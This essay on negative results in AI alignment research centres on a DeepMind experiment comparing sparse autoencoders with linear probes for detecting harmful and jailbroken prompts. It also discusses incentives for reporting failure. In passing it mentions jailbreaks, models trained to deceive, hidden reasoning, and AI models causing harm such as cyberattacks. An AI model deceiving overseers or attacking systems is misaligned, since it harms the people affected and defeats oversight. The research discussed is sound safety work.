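As a language model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite those numbers as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each entry, called a latent, would correspond to an understandable concept. If so, they might be able to use the latents to follow a model's reasoning and detect deception. But nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so it was hard to tell how well the method worked.

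In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to be useful for ambitious tasks, they should already help with something practical. They chose detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the user disguises the request with a jailbreak, a prompt that tries to get around a model's safeguards.

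The simpler method was a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activations with labelled examples. The team expected it to do well on prompts like its training examples. But they thought a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous prompt.

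The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, meaning it would rate a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. Classifiers that used a single latent could not even fit the training data. Those that used about 20 latents fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. These results were the opposite of what the team had predicted.

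The team tried hard to give the method a fair chance. They suspected that their autoencoders had missed concepts specific to conversations, so they trained some from scratch on chat data and adapted others. Adapting them helped, but closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, so the autoencoder seemed to be losing relevant information.

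One success with the autoencoders complicated the comparison. The team used them to discover that one set of harmless prompts contained questions while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a classifier could have told them apart by detecting question marks. The team fixed this before running the final tests, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

### What the negative results ruled out

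The team suggested that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not isolate it. They also suggested that the dictionary might be missing some of the relevant concepts or have learned them badly. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, so it did not show whether the method was wrong or just needed improvement.

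The team said these results alone would not have made them change direction. They were also influenced by negative results on other tasks and a shortage of convincing successes. They made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and turned to other topics, such as models deliberately trained to deceive. They kept the method as a tool for exploring data and said they might return to it if someone made progress on its main problems. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well.

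Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, doubted that the experiment tested what the team thought it did, because even an autoencoder that found every concept perfectly might not beat a linear probe at this task. Marks thought the results showed more about the limits of interpretability in general, in a setting where there had been little reason to expect it to help. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the team had based its decision on many pieces of evidence. Nanda would have been happy with performance close to the linear probe's, but thought such a clear gap meant the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

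Marks's objection is a strong reason not to treat this experiment as a verdict on sparse autoencoders. It counts less against the decision, because a team choosing what to work on needs to know whether a tool is useful as well as whether it is accurate.

Other evidence supported the team's caution. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a wide range of datasets and found that it rarely did better than good simple methods. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-wrote that paper, so it was not fully independent confirmation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used an artificial test with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

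Later work also showed that a reviewer should interpret these failures narrowly, because the failure of one method for reading a model's activations did not mean that all methods would fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained models to describe activations in ordinary language, and the descriptions helped in safety audits. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that most individual neurons are understandable and that researchers had been wrong to think they needed a second network to untangle the first. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

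The negative results would probably have been more useful earlier, when fewer people were working on the method. One commenter found in 2023 that a very simple technique worked well for both classifying and steering a model's behaviour. The finding appeared only as a figure in a larger paper, and the commenter later thought it should perhaps have been a separate paper.

### What a salaried team risks by changing course

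Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction, for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more attention to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text is going better.

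Demand for practical results has also grown. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what they write. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models have behaved badly, such as cyberattacks on real systems. A reviewer shouldn't treat this change of priorities as a negative result in itself, since a team can leave a promising agenda when something else becomes urgent.

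Changing course is much less risky for a salaried team than for an independent researcher. Team members may lose status or find that years of specialised knowledge are worth less, and someone hired for the old agenda may want to leave. But they normally still have a salary, colleagues, computing power and another project to work on. DeepMind's team even gained some credit from its negative results. The forum's editors promoted its post because it reported them and explained how much they had changed the team's views.

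An independent researcher who reports that their agenda has failed may be out of work when the grant ends. Suppose a funder renews 50% of people who say their agenda is promising and 20% of those who say it has failed. If the renewal is worth $75,000, honestly reporting failure costs the researcher $22,500 on average. The funder can remove this penalty by making renewal depend on the quality of the work and the plan for what to do next.

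When a large team at DeepMind or Anthropic moves away from an agenda, independent researchers who still work on it probably lose potential employers, collaborators and referees. These researchers may have good reasons to continue, especially if the team changed direction to meet its company's immediate needs.

Some critics think teams are now too quick to leave slow research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability by its performance on practical tasks, because the hope was always that understanding neural networks would pay off in ways nobody could specify in advance. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. These arguments give some funders good reason to keep supporting slow work. But they apply equally well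 to an agenda that will never succeed, so a researcher can't use them to decide when to stop.

### Registered reports and journals

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known, with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports, so negative results were 14 times as common when journals could not choose papers by their results.

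Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason for the difference is that registered reports reduce selective publication and false positives. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, so a fairer process may not explain all of it. Registering a plan without a journal's promise to publish may have less effect. In another comparison in psychology, 64% of results were positive in papers with a registered plan, compared with 79% in other papers.

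The sparse autoencoder experiment would have suited this format. The team had a clear prediction, a simple method to compare against and a separate set of test prompts. Reviewers could also have raised Marks's objection before the experiment, in time for the team to add a test that addressed it. But the review might have taken months, which is too long for a fellow with ten weeks of funding.

There is little sign that alignment funders or journals used registered reports in 2025 or 2026. *An Alignment Journal*, a peer-reviewed journal announced in 2026, plans to start with conceptual and theoretical work, which could help researchers whose results are hard for outsiders to assess. When a reader suggested registered reports for expensive computing experiments, jessriedel, one of the people behind the journal, agreed that selective reporting was a problem. But fixing it would mean requiring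 researchers to register experiments in advance, and a single journal that required this might lose papers to others.

Negative results can already reach good venues. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues published theirs at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences in the field. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to succeed, but promising results kept disappearing when they compared the method with stronger alternatives. They concluded in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that "a rigorous negative is still an important contribution". Kantamneni, the paper's first author, later helped lead the work on natural language autoencoders at Anthropic. So a prominent negative result doesn't have to end a career, but this one concerned a popular method. A careful refutation of an agenda with ten adherents would probably attract much less interest.

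Workshops and forum posts are quicker and more open to unfinished work, but they count for less with employers. According to the journal's policy announcement, workshops don't provide formal publications for career progression, and feedback on forums is very uneven. A researcher leaving an unconventional agenda may therefore want to write a forum post for the few people who need the details and a short paper for everyone else.

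### Prizes and final reports

Prizes can make negative results harder to find, because competitors have little reason to tell their rivals what didn't work. *AI safety prizes* warns that prizes discourage collaboration and open science, which is a problem when it would help people to hear about failed research directions.

Suppose ten researchers are competing for $100,000, and one discovers after a month that the obvious approach cannot work. If the other nine each waste a month on it, that costs about $56,000 at $75,000 a year per researcher. If sharing the discovery would reduce the first researcher's chance of winning by five percentage points, it would cost them $5,000 in expected winnings. A separate $10,000 prize for reporting the dead end would make it worth sharing.

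Most funders could start more simply, by giving a final report as much weight as a paper when they decide on renewal. In it, the researcher should explain what they tried, why they stopped, and what a newcomer could reuse, and make the best case for continuing. Two weeks of writing would cost about $2,900 at the same rate of pay. A one-in-four chance of saving someone else two months would justify that cost.

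The funder also needs to know which projects were meant to be risky. Otherwise, it can describe any success as evidence of good judgement and any failure as a brave attempt. One proposal is to label high-risk grants when making them and spend about 2% of the money on an outside evaluation. A funder that gives away $1 million a year could then spend $60,000 on an evaluation every three years, enough to pay a capable person for several months.

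### When a rejection is worth as much as a proposal

The earlier proposal to give rejections as much credit as new ideas makes sense if there are many possible approaches and little evidence about which will work.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible approaches, exactly one of which works, and the field has time to try 50. It has a 5% chance of finding the right one. One more attempt raises that chance by 0.1 percentage points. An argument that correctly rules out half the approaches doubles the chance to 10%. Even if there is a 20% chance that the argument is worthless, the chance of finding the right approach is still 9%.

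The example assumes that researchers would otherwise have chosen at random, and that people accept the argument and act on it. But researchers already ignore most bad ideas, and ruling out approaches that nobody would have tried achieves nothing. A rejection is most valuable when it covers a large class of approaches that people are working on or seriously considering.

The argument should also identify the assumption the approaches depend on. Suppose a researcher shows that a family of methods for detecting deception needs correct labels for cases that no person can label. Someone with a new method can then check whether it needs such labels too. If the researcher had shown only that five methods failed, the next person would have little reason to expect a sixth to fail.

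### Failures that are hard to interpret

Conceptual agendas rarely fail as clearly as an experiment with a score. A researcher trying to define what it means for an AI system to have a goal may still have no good definition after two years. Perhaps none exists, or perhaps the researcher needed another month. Even Refine's rule for closing ideas allowed participants to drop an idea because it wasn't a priority, so a dropped idea wasn't necessarily false.

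A funder can make such work easier to judge by asking at the start for a few cases that the theory must handle. For example, a good definition of a goal might have to apply to a chess program, exclude a falling rock, and give the same answer when someone rewrites a program without changing what it does. If the researcher proves after two years that no definition of a certain kind can meet all three conditions, that would be a strong negative result. If they can only report that six attempts failed, the reviewer should give credit for useful counterexamples but not treat the question as closed.

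The cases may turn out to be badly chosen, and a researcher who discovers this has made progress. The reviewer should therefore allow changes to them, provided the researcher recorded the changes and the reasons for them at the time.

Even a clear failure may not show that an approach is wrong. Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to distinguish fundamental problems with sparse autoencoders from fixable ones. A final report should specify which version of an approach failed, on what task and with how much effort, and what new result would justify another attempt. This protects the next researcher from repeating the same work or avoiding a whole field because of one bad experiment.

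People will also try to game any system that gives credit for failure. The easiest way is to refute ideas that nobody believes, since a researcher could reject 20 of them in a month and claim to have narrowed the search. Another is to test a serious idea badly and announce that it failed. This is harder to catch when evaluators can't see how much effort went into the test.

A funder can guard against both by asking a supporter of the approach, before work begins, whether they expect it to pass the planned test and whether failure would change their mind. If either answer is no, the researcher should choose a different test. Supporters may reject every test that could embarrass them, so those who object should have to suggest a better one. If the researcher is the only supporter, as may happen with a very unusual agenda, the funder could pay someone else to spend a week trying to rescue the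 idea before accepting that it has failed.

The funder should also check a few reports by rerunning code, following a proof or asking the researcher to explain a discarded idea in person. If the funder checks one report in five at random, someone who submits five fake reports has a 67% chance of facing at least one check. A dishonest researcher may escape detection once, but would find it hard to build a career on failures that nobody else can reproduce or use.
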